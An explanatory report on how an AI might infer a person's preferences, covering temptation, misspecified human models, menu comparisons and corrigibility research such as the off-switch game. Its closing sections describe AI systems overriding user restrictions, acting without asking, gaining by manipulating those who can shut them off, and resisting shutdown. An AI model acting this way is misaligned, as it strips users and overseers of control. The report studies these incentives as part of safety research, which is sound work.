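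One study tested the problem in four simulated grid worlds, where a robot had to reach a goal and might cross lava on the way. A simulated human showed the robot the best route from a limited set, but the robot interpreted that route as a choice from a different set. The study measured *regret*, the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set.

| The robot's idea of the human's options | Was the best route open to the human? | Average regret |
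|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and includes extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| Includes extra ones | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and includes extra ones | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did. A wrong set can even help by chance if it makes the robot more confident in the true reward. The average in the last row is high because a few cases had very large regret, up to 24.7.

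Reading a commitment as a preference leads to disaster when the human's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes was available. In one case, the human could choose between only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picked the slightly better one. The robot didn't know about the other bad route and assumed that several shorter, safer ones were available. It inferred that the human wanted to walk a long way through lava.

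In a fifth world, the simulated human had a more natural bias. It considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end. The robot assumed that the human had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. This mistake about one route led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes the last row less likely. But that helps only if the best option was available. Ana's case belongs in the fourth row, because the assistant added an option she didn't have that would have been better than any she did have. An assistant could avoid this mistake by checking which edits the app allows, though it is harder to know which of them she noticed.

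The AI may instead misread its own menu. In one example by Kops and Tsakas, an AI has the same preferences as the person it serves but mistakes each option for another. Suppose Ana and her assistant both rank salad first, soup second and cake third, but the assistant mistakes salad for soup, soup for cake, and cake for salad.

| Ana's list | What the assistant takes it to be | What the assistant picks |
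|---|---|---|
| Salad, soup, cake | Soup, cake, salad | Salad |
| Salad, soup | Soup, cake | Soup |
| Salad, cake | Soup, salad | Salad |
| Soup, cake | Cake, salad | Salad |

The mix-up has no effect while all three dishes are on the list. If Ana then deletes salad, the assistant keeps picking it. It would seem to her that the assistant is ignoring her deletion, although it is choosing the best dish based on its reading of the list.

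Kops and Tsakas prove that an AI could always pick something from the list whatever its preferences, so checking for this isn't enough. A stronger test is whether its picks are consistent across lists. If it picks salad when soup is available, it should never pick soup when salad is available. The assistant in the table fails, since it picks soup from the list of salad and soup. An AI passes exactly when it behaves as if it reads every list correctly and has a stable ranking. Ana would still have to check that the ranking matches hers.

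### How accurate does the model of the human have to be?

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters how much damage small errors do. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A learner that treated these people as rational apart from noise often did worse than if it had kept its initial beliefs. After five deletions, Ana's assistant is also worse off than when it started, because it gives the truth about the slice a probability of 0.04, down from 0.50.

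In many cases in the same simulations, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. This could hold even when the learner's model of short-sightedness differed from the true one.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make people easier to understand, provided the learner models it correctly. In one simulation, a driver had one of four possible sets of preferences. A far-sighted driver merged between two cars in much the same way with any of the four, but a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake, which revealed those preferences. Ana's deletions may be informative for the same reason. If she placed her own orders and no dish tempted her, she would have no reason to delete any, so her deletions show which dishes she struggles with.

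Researchers disagree about what happens when an AI's model of a human is nearly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that, for any behavior observed in a task with continuous actions, one can construct a human who differs arbitrarily little from the AI's model but whose reward the AI would still get badly wrong. The construction is artificial because it places the human's biases exactly on the actions the AI happened to observe.

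In the encouraging result, the average error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. This requires *strong log-concavity*, a condition on how the probability of each action changes with the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model more like the real players, its estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved. But the pad's position was the only thing the model had to infer.

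Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and don't establish whether log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two rewards. If salad is worth 4 and cake 1, multiplying both values by ten changes the reward a lot numerically, but salad is still the better choice. If salad is worth 0.01 and cake 0, swapping the values barely changes the reward numerically but makes cake the better choice.

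The gloomier view seems more accurate for people who fear temptation. Ana's orders depend only on c + t, so any c and t with the same sum fit them equally well. Log-concavity also fails, because she is equally likely to delete the cake entry over a wide range of values for the slice. The encouraging theorem therefore doesn't apply to her, although it may apply to people whose biases are more like misjudging gravity.

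A model can also be wrong about what people believe about the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers people who rate an agent's possible routes to train it. A rater who thinks the agent will make no mistakes may prefer a short route that would be disastrous for a more error-prone agent. In the paper's human study, the researchers changed participants' stated preferences by changing their beliefs about what the agent could do. Likewise, an assistant that improves after an update may misread deletions that Ana made when she thought it was less capable.

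### When the model is right and the reward is still wrong

Impatience causes a problem that a correct model doesn't solve. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits, which come a step later, have a reward of 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, joining and then exercising looks worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 from home, so it looks better than staying home. At the gym, exercising looks worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so leaving looks better.

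What the person does depends on how they handle this reversal. A *resolute* person joins and exercises as planned. A naive person joins and then leaves without exercising. A sophisticated person foresees leaving and doesn't join. All three have the same reward, so an AI that assumed the wrong type could easily infer the wrong reward.

Suppose the AI knows exactly which type the person is and how they discount, and can watch them forever. Its task is to advise them as a patient friend would, without the bias. Skalse and Abate proved that it generally can't, because different rewards produce exactly the same behaviour in the impatient person but call for different advice. The following example is worked out here by their method.

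| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Leaving the gym without exercising | 0 | −30 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Value of joining and exercising, seen from home | 1 | 1 |
| Value of joining and leaving, seen from home | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage of exercising over leaving, seen from the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Total for joining and exercising, without discounting | 13 | −2 |

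Staying at home is worth 0 under both rewards. Compared with the first reward, the second subtracts 30 from anything the person does on arriving at the gym and adds 15 to joining. From home, the arrival is one step away and counts for half, so the two changes cancel out. They don't cancel out for a patient friend, who would recommend joining under the first reward and staying at home under the second.

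This happens in nearly every environment where a person's actions affect what comes next, unless the person and the adviser discount the first step equally. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a wrong guess about the discount rate alone can cause similar problems for many standard learning algorithms.

Common sense does rule out the second reward, since hardly anyone enjoys signing a gym contract that much. Assumptions of this kind can make the problem solvable. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) gives conditions under which an automated adviser can infer both an investor's values and an unusual pattern of discounting from an optimal plan. It assumes that the investor values only spending and final wealth, whereas Skalse and Abate allow a reward for any action in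 any situation. The learning algorithm that Cao, Wu and Xu tested assumes ordinary exponential discounting, so it doesn't yet show that the method works for impatient people.

An AI that has learned about temptation may also infer it where there is none. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) points out that people can seem impatient because they are uncertain about the future. Someone who takes $100 today may doubt that the $110 will arrive tomorrow. If Ana removes liver from her options because she can't stand it, an assistant that suspects she secretly craves it might order it for her as a treat.

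## What evidence can tell the explanations apart?

If Ana may be tempted, an assistant that can't tell whether she hates a dish or craves it can't work out which dishes are good for her from her orders alone, however many it sees. Milli proved that, for any record of choices from menus, some other tempted person would have made exactly the same choices but ranks the options, considered one at a time, in the opposite order.

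The proof relies on the fact that a tempted person's choices depend only on consumption utility, c + t. It keeps that sum fixed and reverses c:

1. Number Ana's options from 1 to n, starting with the one that has the highest c.
2. Invent a neighbour for whom option number i has a commitment utility of i. Ana's best option is now the neighbour's worst, and so on down the list.
3. Give the neighbour a temptation utility of c + t − i for that option, where c and t are Ana's.
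4. The neighbour's two utilities again add up to c + t, so Ana and the neighbour choose the same option from every menu.

(The dissertation prints −i for the new commitment utility, which would leave the order unchanged. Reversing the signs repairs the proof.)

Here is an example with three dishes.

| Dish | Ana's c | Ana's t | Neighbour's c | Neighbour's t | c + t for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
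| Salad | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Soup | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cake | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Ana and the neighbour both order cake whenever it is on the list and salad when it isn't. Deleting cake raises the value of Ana's list from 1 to 4 but lowers the value of the neighbour's from 3 to 1. The neighbour thinks cake is the best dish and, without it, is tempted into ordering salad instead of a better soup. An assistant could take orders from one of them for decades without learning whether that person was Ana or the neighbour.

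An assistant can rule out the neighbour if it knows that hardly anyone has trouble resisting a salad, but it can't have learned that from the orders.

### Goals and irrationality

The problem also arises without temptation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough, for instance if it ignores the reward.

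The usual remedy for such ambiguity is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and they find that it doesn't help. Applied to Ana, these three explanations are all about as simple as an explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
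- At every moment she wants to do anything else, and always picks the worst action.

Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which any complete explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible explanation must also specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point without proving it. They do prove that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. So even an AI that had found the right explanation would have no reason based on simplicity to prefer it to its exact opposite.

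More observation wouldn't help either, because the argument already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting against their own interests. One modest assumption of this kind is that salad is rarely a temptation.

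Multiple rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem that Rawat and Rust say economics and machine learning share, but an AI can sometimes do well without solving it. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps learned a reward for routes from 110 million trips, and that its recommendations improved by 16–24% on a measure of route quality. Learning what drivers choose is enough if they mostly choose routes that suit them, but it isn't enough for a tempted person, who may choose things she is trying to avoid.

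### What menu comparisons add

Since second-stage choices aren't enough, Milli proposes asking about the first stage. In a *menu comparison*, Ana says which of two lists she would rather face, or that she doesn't mind. Two dishes make three possible lists: salad alone, cake alone and both. If Ana fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, her ranking of the three lists reveals how she ranks the dishes in all three senses.

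| Her ranking of the lists | Better dish on its own (c) | Dish she orders from both (c + t) | More tempting dish (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad = both > cake | Salad | Salad | Salad |
| Cake > salad = both | Cake | Salad | Salad |
| Salad > both = cake | Salad | Cake | Cake |
| Both = cake > salad | Cake | Cake | Cake |
| Salad > both > cake | Salad | Salad | Cake |
| Cake > both > salad | Cake | Cake | Salad |

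The table has only six rows because two of the eight combinations are impossible. If Ana orders salad even though cake is more tempting, salad must be better on its own, because otherwise nothing would outweigh the temptation. The same is true with the dishes swapped.

The assistant needs to ask only two questions to find the right row. It asks whether the person prefers the list with both dishes or salad alone, and then whether they prefer the list with both or cake alone. If Ana prefers salad alone to the list with both, cake tempts her. If she also prefers the list with both to cake alone, she expects to resist it. The first question separates Ana from her neighbour, which no record of their orders could do, because Ana would rather have salad alone and her neighbour would rather have the list with both.

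For a longer list of n dishes, Milli gives an algorithm with three steps:

1. Use pairs of questions like these to sort the dishes by consumption utility and by temptation utility. This takes about n log n comparisons.
2. Group the menus. A menu's value depends only on the dish Ana would order from it and the most tempting dish on it, so menus that share both are equally good. There are at most n(n + 1)/2 groups.
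3. Sort the groups by comparing one menu from each. This can take about n² log n comparisons.

Thirty dishes make more than a billion menus but at most 465 groups. By a rough count, sorting the groups takes up to 3,700 questions, and the first step adds fewer than 500. That is far fewer than sorting a billion menus directly would take, but 4,000 questions is still more than anyone would answer.

Milli's method that uses fewer comparisons replaces the third step. It asks about random pairs of menus to estimate how much each place in the two orders contributes to a menu's value. It needs about n log n comparisons in total for a fixed level of accuracy. Milli measures accuracy by the share of all pairs of menus that the method orders wrongly. This measure may not suit Ana's assistant. A random menu drawn from thirty dishes contains about fifteen, and only thirty of the billion menus contain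 a single dish. The method could therefore order nearly all pairs correctly and still be wrong about many of the one-dish lists, which show what is good for her.

But an assistant rarely needs the whole ranking. To choose dinners for Ana, it needs only her ranking of one-dish lists, which it can learn by asking at most about 120 questions. Two questions are enough to find out whether cake tempts her away from salad.

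### When the answers mislead

Milli's algorithms assume that Ana answers without error, that no two dishes tie on any of the three utilities, and that she is sophisticated and not tempted when the assistant asks.

Errors matter most where the table relies on indifference. Suppose cake doesn't tempt Ana and she would order the salad anyway, so she doesn't mind whether cake is on the list. If the assistant makes her pick between salad alone and both, she may pick at random, and half the time she will seem to fear temptation. If it asks three times, the chance that all three answers suggest this is one in eight, as long as she doesn't repeat her earlier answer out of habit. Real choices about commitment contain a lot of this noise, as Carrera and colleagues found with their gym contracts. It is safer to let Ana say that she doesn't mind, and to count a preference only if she would go to a little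 trouble for it.

Ties cause problems mainly when two dishes are equally good on their own. If salad and cake both have c = 4, all three lists are worth 4 to Ana, so her answers can't show which dish she would order or which one tempts her.

If Ana is naive, she expects to order salad whatever else is available. On Sunday she says that a list with only salad is as good as a list with both, so the assistant puts her in the first row of the table and concludes that salad tempts her more than cake does. On Tuesday she orders cake. Noor makes sophistication testable. If Ana thinks salad alone is better than cake alone, then adding salad to a list with only cake should improve it for her exactly when she would choose salad over cake. She fails the test if she says the addition is an improvement but then always orders cake. Lipman and Pesendorfer call this self-deception, because the person values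 an option that they will never take. The assistant can therefore use Ana's orders to check whether to believe her answers, even though the orders alone can't reveal her preferences.

They can also distinguish temptation from motives that resemble it. In the earlier example of regret, salad alone was worth 4 to Ana, and both the full list and cake alone were worth 3. That ranking belongs in the third row, which predicts that she orders cake, but a person who fears regret orders the salad. Shame is harder to tell from temptation. The donation request had the same numbers as salad and cake, so both the rankings and the choices can match.

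A person can also be tempted while answering. Noor's remedy of asking about a more distant date applies here, and Milli likewise advises asking when the person is reflective.

Some answers don't fit the table. If Ana isn't indifferent between salad alone and cake alone, she could rank the three lists in ten ways, and the table includes only six. In two of the other four, the list with both dishes comes first, which suggests she is unsure what she will want. In the last two it comes last, as in the guilt example. An assistant that gets any of these four answers should stop using the algorithm, because the answer is evidence that the formula doesn't describe her.

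The experiment in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* was designed to distinguish temptation from uncertainty by charging people for commitment or flexibility. It offered 357 people a choice between a $7 coffee-shop voucher, with their name and favourite drink published on a website, and a $5 voucher that kept those details private. They could choose immediately, or wait a week and learn more about the website first. Everyone received their voucher at the same time, regardless of when they chose. The table shows what people did when both options for timing were free, when waiting cost $1, and when choosing immediately cost $1.

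| Charge | Chose privacy at once | Chose publication at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| $1 for waiting | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| $1 for deciding at once | 10% | 29% | 61% |

The article infers that the 14% who paid to wait wanted flexibility and that the 10% who paid to lock in their privacy feared temptation. It concludes that uncertainty is the main reason people give away data they say they value.

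The evidence for this is weak. The two percentages represent 17 and 12 people, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Also, 29% of people paid a dollar to choose publication immediately, and they can't have been protecting themselves from the temptation to choose it. They probably wanted to be finished with the matter, and some of the 12 may have wanted the same. The article also stresses that a charge for deciding immediately changed more people's choices than a charge for waiting did. But only 22% waited when neither cost anything, so a charge for waiting could deter far fewer people.

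The design is still more informative than offering commitment alone, which can't show whether someone wants flexibility. Ana's assistant could let her choose between settling Tuesday's list on Sunday and leaving it open until noon on Tuesday, and see which option she will take extra trouble to get.

### Changing the circumstances

Even perfect answers about how Ana ranks menus leave one ambiguity when the assistant does the choosing. She could rank every menu the same way whether she distrusts the assistant or herself. To tell which, the assistant needs to see what she does when something other than the menu changes.

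The following predictions were derived for this report, not taken from a source. They assume that Ana has deleted cake from a list her assistant usually chooses from, and that she notices each change.

| What changes | She dislikes cake | She fears temptation | She distrusts the assistant | An outside cause removed cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana starts choosing, and the assistant only obeys | Has no reason to restore it or to keep it off | Keeps it off | Restores it | It stays off |
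| The assistant must ask before ordering cake | Keeps it off, to avoid pointless questions | Keeps it off, since the question would tempt her | Restores it | It stays off |
| The assistant's record improves | Has no reason to restore it | Keeps it off | Restores it | It stays off |
| Temptation is near, as on a hungry evening | No change | Tries to restore it | No change | No change |
| Ana can also limit her own access to cake | Has little reason to, though she may not buy any | Limits it | Leaves it alone | Depends on the cause |

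Distrust is the easiest explanation to test because, if it is correct, three different changes should make Ana restore the cake. But if one of those changes is a better record and she hasn't seen it, the assistant can't infer anything from her leaving the list unchanged.

If someone deletes cake from her options because she fears temptation, she should tend to delete it when she isn't hungry and want it back when she is. Under the other explanations, hunger shouldn't matter. If she deletes cake on Sunday mornings and tries to restore it on Tuesday nights, the pattern is hard to explain by anything but fear of temptation, unless her plans or her guests change just as regularly.

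Cake staying off the list is weaker evidence than Ana restoring it. People often leave settings alone, so a dish can stay off for months after the reason for deleting it has gone. The predictions in the table assume that Ana thinks about the list again, which she may not do for a long time.

The same changes help with the office assistant. Suppose its user has refused to let it delete files, and the vendor then adds a step requiring the user to approve each deletion. If the user now grants the permission, they were probably worried about mistakes. If they still refuse, they may want to keep the files, or may find it quicker to delete them by hand than to approve requests. The user's own behaviour can help distinguish these two explanations, since someone who regularly empties the folder doesn't want to keep everything in it.

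### Combining the evidence

Observations like these rarely rule an explanation out, so the assistant should use Bayes' theorem to update its probabilities. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions. Suppose that exactly one of dislike, self-control and distrust explains Ana's deletion, and that all three are equally likely.

The assistant now learns that she has also cleared the cake out of her own cupboard. Suppose she would do this with probability 0.2 if she dislikes cake, 0.7 if she fears temptation, and 0.05 if she distrusts the assistant. Because the prior probabilities are equal, they cancel, and the probability of self-control becomes

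0.7 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.05) = 0.74.

Suppose instead that she allows cake back on the list once the assistant must ask before ordering it. If she would do this with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.8 under the same three explanations, the probability of distrust becomes

0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.73.

The table adds what the assistant should conclude if she does neither of these things when she could, or if she does both.

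| What Ana does | Dislike | Self-control | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears her cupboard | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Leaves her cupboard alone | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Allows cake if the assistant must ask | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Refuses cake even if the assistant must ask | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Clears her cupboard and allows cake if the assistant must ask | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

If Ana refuses cake even when the assistant must ask her before ordering it, distrust becomes unlikely, but dislike and self-control remain almost equally probable. Looking in her cupboard would better distinguish those two, but the assistant may have no way to see inside, and she may not want it to look. It can, however, offer at any time, preferably on a Sunday, to ask before ordering cake.

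The last row multiplies the probabilities of the two acts, which assumes that they are independent once we know Ana's reason. It also has to treat one of the acts as surprising. But Ana may both distrust the assistant and fear temptation, in which case neither act is surprising. To allow for this, the assistant would have to add the combination as another explanation.

The results also depend on the starting probabilities, which we can't take directly from the commitment rates in experiments. If dislike is three times as common as either of the other reasons, the cleared cupboard raises the probability of self-control only to 0.52, and the probability of dislike is 0.44.

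Leaving out an explanation can mislead an assistant as much as a bad prior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ana deleted cake because someone in her household has developed an allergy, and a 30% chance for each of the other three reasons. If she would clear the cupboard with probability 0.9 in the allergy case, seeing her clear it raises the probability of an allergy to 0.24 and that of self-control to only 0.56. An assistant that had never considered allergies would be too confident that her reason was self-control, and its calculation would not reveal the omission.

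Evans and colleagues faced a similar gap. When the noodle shop was closed, a walker's choice of the long way to the café could be evidence of a taste for noodles only if the walker believed the shop was open. Their learner therefore had to infer tastes and beliefs together. For Ana's assistant, the belief that matters most is what she expects it to do with the list.

### Asking for the reason

The assistant could also ask Ana why she deleted the cake. It might learn more from one honest answer than from months of watching, and she might give a reason it hadn't thought of, such as the allergy.

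But each question interrupts her, and people who face many prompts stop reading them. If she deleted cake to stop thinking about it, asking her about cake defeats the purpose. She may also prefer not to give the real reason, because observers tend to think less of people who use commitment to control themselves. She might say "I don't like it" instead, particularly where her family can see the answer.

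This makes some answers more credible than others. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that Ana always tells the truth if she dislikes cake. If she fears temptation, she admits it 60% of the time and otherwise says that she dislikes cake. If she distrusts the assistant, she admits that 80% of the time and otherwise gives the same excuse. Starting from equal probabilities, the answer "I don't like it" makes dislike the true reason with a probability of only

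1 ÷ (1 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.63.

If she had said that she can't resist cake, the assistant could be certain that this was true, because in this example nobody gives that answer falsely. In reality somebody might, but an embarrassing answer is still usually better evidence than a convenient one.

Ana may also be honestly mistaken about herself. Armstrong and Mindermann point to research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. In other research, people sometimes reversed their judgement after hearing an argument about which choice was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that an AI can't simply adopt a person's own account of when they are being irrational. It can treat that account as evidence, like the cupboard, and check it against what the person does.

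A question about a particular case may be easier to answer than one about motives. On Sunday, the assistant could ask, "If you ask me for cake on Tuesday night, should I order it?" If Ana distrusts the assistant's choices, she should say yes, because the choice would be hers. If she fears temptation, she should say no. If she dislikes cake, she will probably say she won't ask.

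## Should an AI keep to a restriction whose reason it does not know?

An assistant often has to act before anyone has explained a restriction. It has to decide whether to comply and what the restriction reveals about reward, which are separate questions. If the office user refuses to permit deletion, the assistant learns little about whether the files are worth keeping, but it should still leave them alone. If Ana deletes cake from the options, the assistant may become sure that she dislikes it, but it should still order one if she requests it for a guest.

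Some researchers hope that compliance will follow from reward learning. An AI that tries to do what is good for a person, but isn't sure what that is, has a reason to let the person stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this hope into a model. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff equals the human's, and switching off is worth 0.

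Suppose the office assistant is thinking of merging two folders, and the merge is equally likely to be worth +3 or −5 to the user. Merging them at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant waits for the user to decide, and the user knows which case it is and always decides correctly, the merge goes ahead only in the half of cases where it is worth +3, so waiting is worth 1.5 on average.

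Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human decides correctly, and is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even if the assistant is 99% sure that the merge is good, waiting is worth 2.97 and acting is worth 2.92. The result requires the human's decision to depend on how good the action is. If something stopped half of all merges at random, as a power cut might, waiting would be worth −0.5 in the original example, and the assistant would do better to switch itself off.

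People also make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, the value of waiting has two parts:

1. Half the time the merge is good, and the user allows it with probability 1 − e. This contributes 0.5 × (1 − e) × 3.
2. Half the time the merge is bad, and the user allows it with probability e. This contributes 0.5 × e × (−5).

The total is 1.5 − 4e, which falls to 0 at e = 0.375. At higher error rates, the assistant should drop the idea without asking, which does little harm. But suppose the merge is equally likely to be worth +5 or −3. Acting is then worth 1 and waiting is worth 2.5 − 4e, so waiting stops being worthwhile at the same error rate, but above it the assistant now merges the folders without asking.

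Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the final say. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

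A restriction is like a refusal that the user has already given, and a confident AI can treat it as a probable mistake. In an example calculated for this report, suppose the merge is again worth +3 or −5, the assistant is 95% sure that it is good, and the user errs 10% of the time. After a refusal, the assistant still gives the merge a 68% chance of being good. Merging against the user's wishes is then worth 0.43 on average, so an assistant that cared only about expected reward would do it.

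### Where deference weakens

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a confident AI can stop deferring to a human even if the human rarely makes mistakes. In one example, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, which could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 on average if the user always answers correctly, because she turns the hotel down in the 10% of cases where it is bad for her. If she answers wrongly with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. The assistant should therefore book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

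In this example, asking includes obeying the answer. If ε is 2%, asking is worth slightly less than 40. If the assistant instead hears the answer and then decides for itself, the value is exactly 40, because it would book the hotel whatever she said. An AI can therefore be willing to learn what people want and still not let them stop it.

Neth also doubts that every AI would want to learn. The mathematician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but the proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact updating can also take more computation than any real system has, so a real AI should have some doubt that it will update correctly.

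The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down the right reward. Neth replies that they would have to give the AI the right prior beliefs instead, which is presumably just as hard.

The 1.2% figure assumes that the user is equally likely to err whether the hotel is wonderful or barely acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people mostly err when little is at stake. In their formula, the human allows an action worth U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes, the reverse of its meaning in the Boltzmann rule. By this report's own calculation, if β is 5, the hotel's user answers wrongly about 6% of the time, but asking is still worth 40.2. Mistakes about small matters therefore do little to weaken the case for deference. Temptation is a bigger problem, because a tempted person's mistakes cluster on the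 tempting options, even when a lot is at stake.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human who first sends the AI a record of choices, from which the AI learns what the human values. They object that the 2017 analysis treated an irrational human as someone who picks the worst option, and instead assume that people have trouble telling similar options apart. Under this assumption, the AI defers to the human only if it is uncertain about the human's values, and even then not always.

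The same researchers tested this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) by running 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned from 30 noisy choices. A learner that kept only its single best estimate of the person's values never deferred. The researchers also proved that if asking carries a penalty, an AI with no uncertainty never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational. People who have to choose between options they can't compare may answer differently on different days, which looks to the AI like error. A permission prompt that offers only "allow" and "deny" could cause this inconsistency and so give an AI less reason to trust the answers.

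The AI may also know something the human doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a user wants to delete some files, and an assistant has code that might do it. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

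| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user on version 2.0 should approve, and a user on version 1.0 should refuse because running the code there is worth −1 on average. This plan is worth 1. The best plan, worth 1.75, is for the assistant to run the version 1.0 code without asking and ask only about the version 2.0 code. The assistant bypasses the version 1.0 user, who is perfectly rational, because that user would sometimes refuse code that works.

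Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information can reduce how often the AI defers, though it never lowers the best achievable payoff. Suppose the user doesn't know which version the computer runs. The user should then approve everything, for a payoff of 0.5, and the assistant loses nothing by always asking. If the user learns the version, always asking yields 0.75 less than the best plan.

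The assistant does better if it can tell the user which version the code is for. The user can then approve exactly the code that works, which is worth 2. So when an assistant thinks a user imposed a restriction because they lacked a fact, it should tell them that fact and leave the decision to them. Garber and colleagues warn that this works reliably only if the AI can pass on everything it knows, since limited communication can also make the AI defer less.

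### Compliance that does not depend on inference

In all these results, whether the AI complies depends on what it believes. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, explains that an AI that is sure of its goal might have an incentive to weaken human control, because people's ability to override it makes it less likely to achieve that goal, whatever the goal is. Suppose an assistant would score 10 on its goal if left alone, and there is a 5% chance that someone will override it and lower its score by 6. The possibility of an override then lowers its expected score by 0.3, whether its goal is tidy folders or healthy dinners.

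A benevolent goal doesn't remove this problem. An AI that cares about people's welfare has no reason to kill them, but it may still gain by making an override less likely, for instance by becoming indispensable. If it adds up the welfare of a million users, manipulating the ten who can switch it off barely changes the total.

Clark describes an incentive but doesn't propose a way to secure compliance. The argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what any AI will do. It also doesn't apply to AIs that are uncertain of their goals or that expect human overrides to correct their mistakes.

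One way to secure compliance is to rank it above everything else. Such preferences are called *lexicographic* because they work like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the AI's task last, below several safety goals. Benavoli and colleagues similarly rank an instruction to shut down above the task. With lexicographic preferences, no gain would be enough for an assistant to break a restriction, whereas with an ordinary penalty of 100, it would do so for a gain of 101.

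Strict priority also means that an assistant would keep to a mistaken restriction however badly this served the user. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* acknowledges that an AI can accept human control without being beneficial, or be beneficial without accepting it. Strict priority can also stop an AI from acting when it is unsure what counts as a violation. If renaming a file had a one in a million chance of deleting it, and doing nothing had none, the assistant would never rename anything. Designers would have to set a level of risk that the assistant may ignore.

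The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving AIs *incomplete preferences*, which means that for some pairs of outcomes, they neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. Such an AI has preferences only between histories of the same length. It wants to do well for as long as it runs, but doesn't prefer running longer, so it has no reason to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose almost randomly between long and short games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in both.

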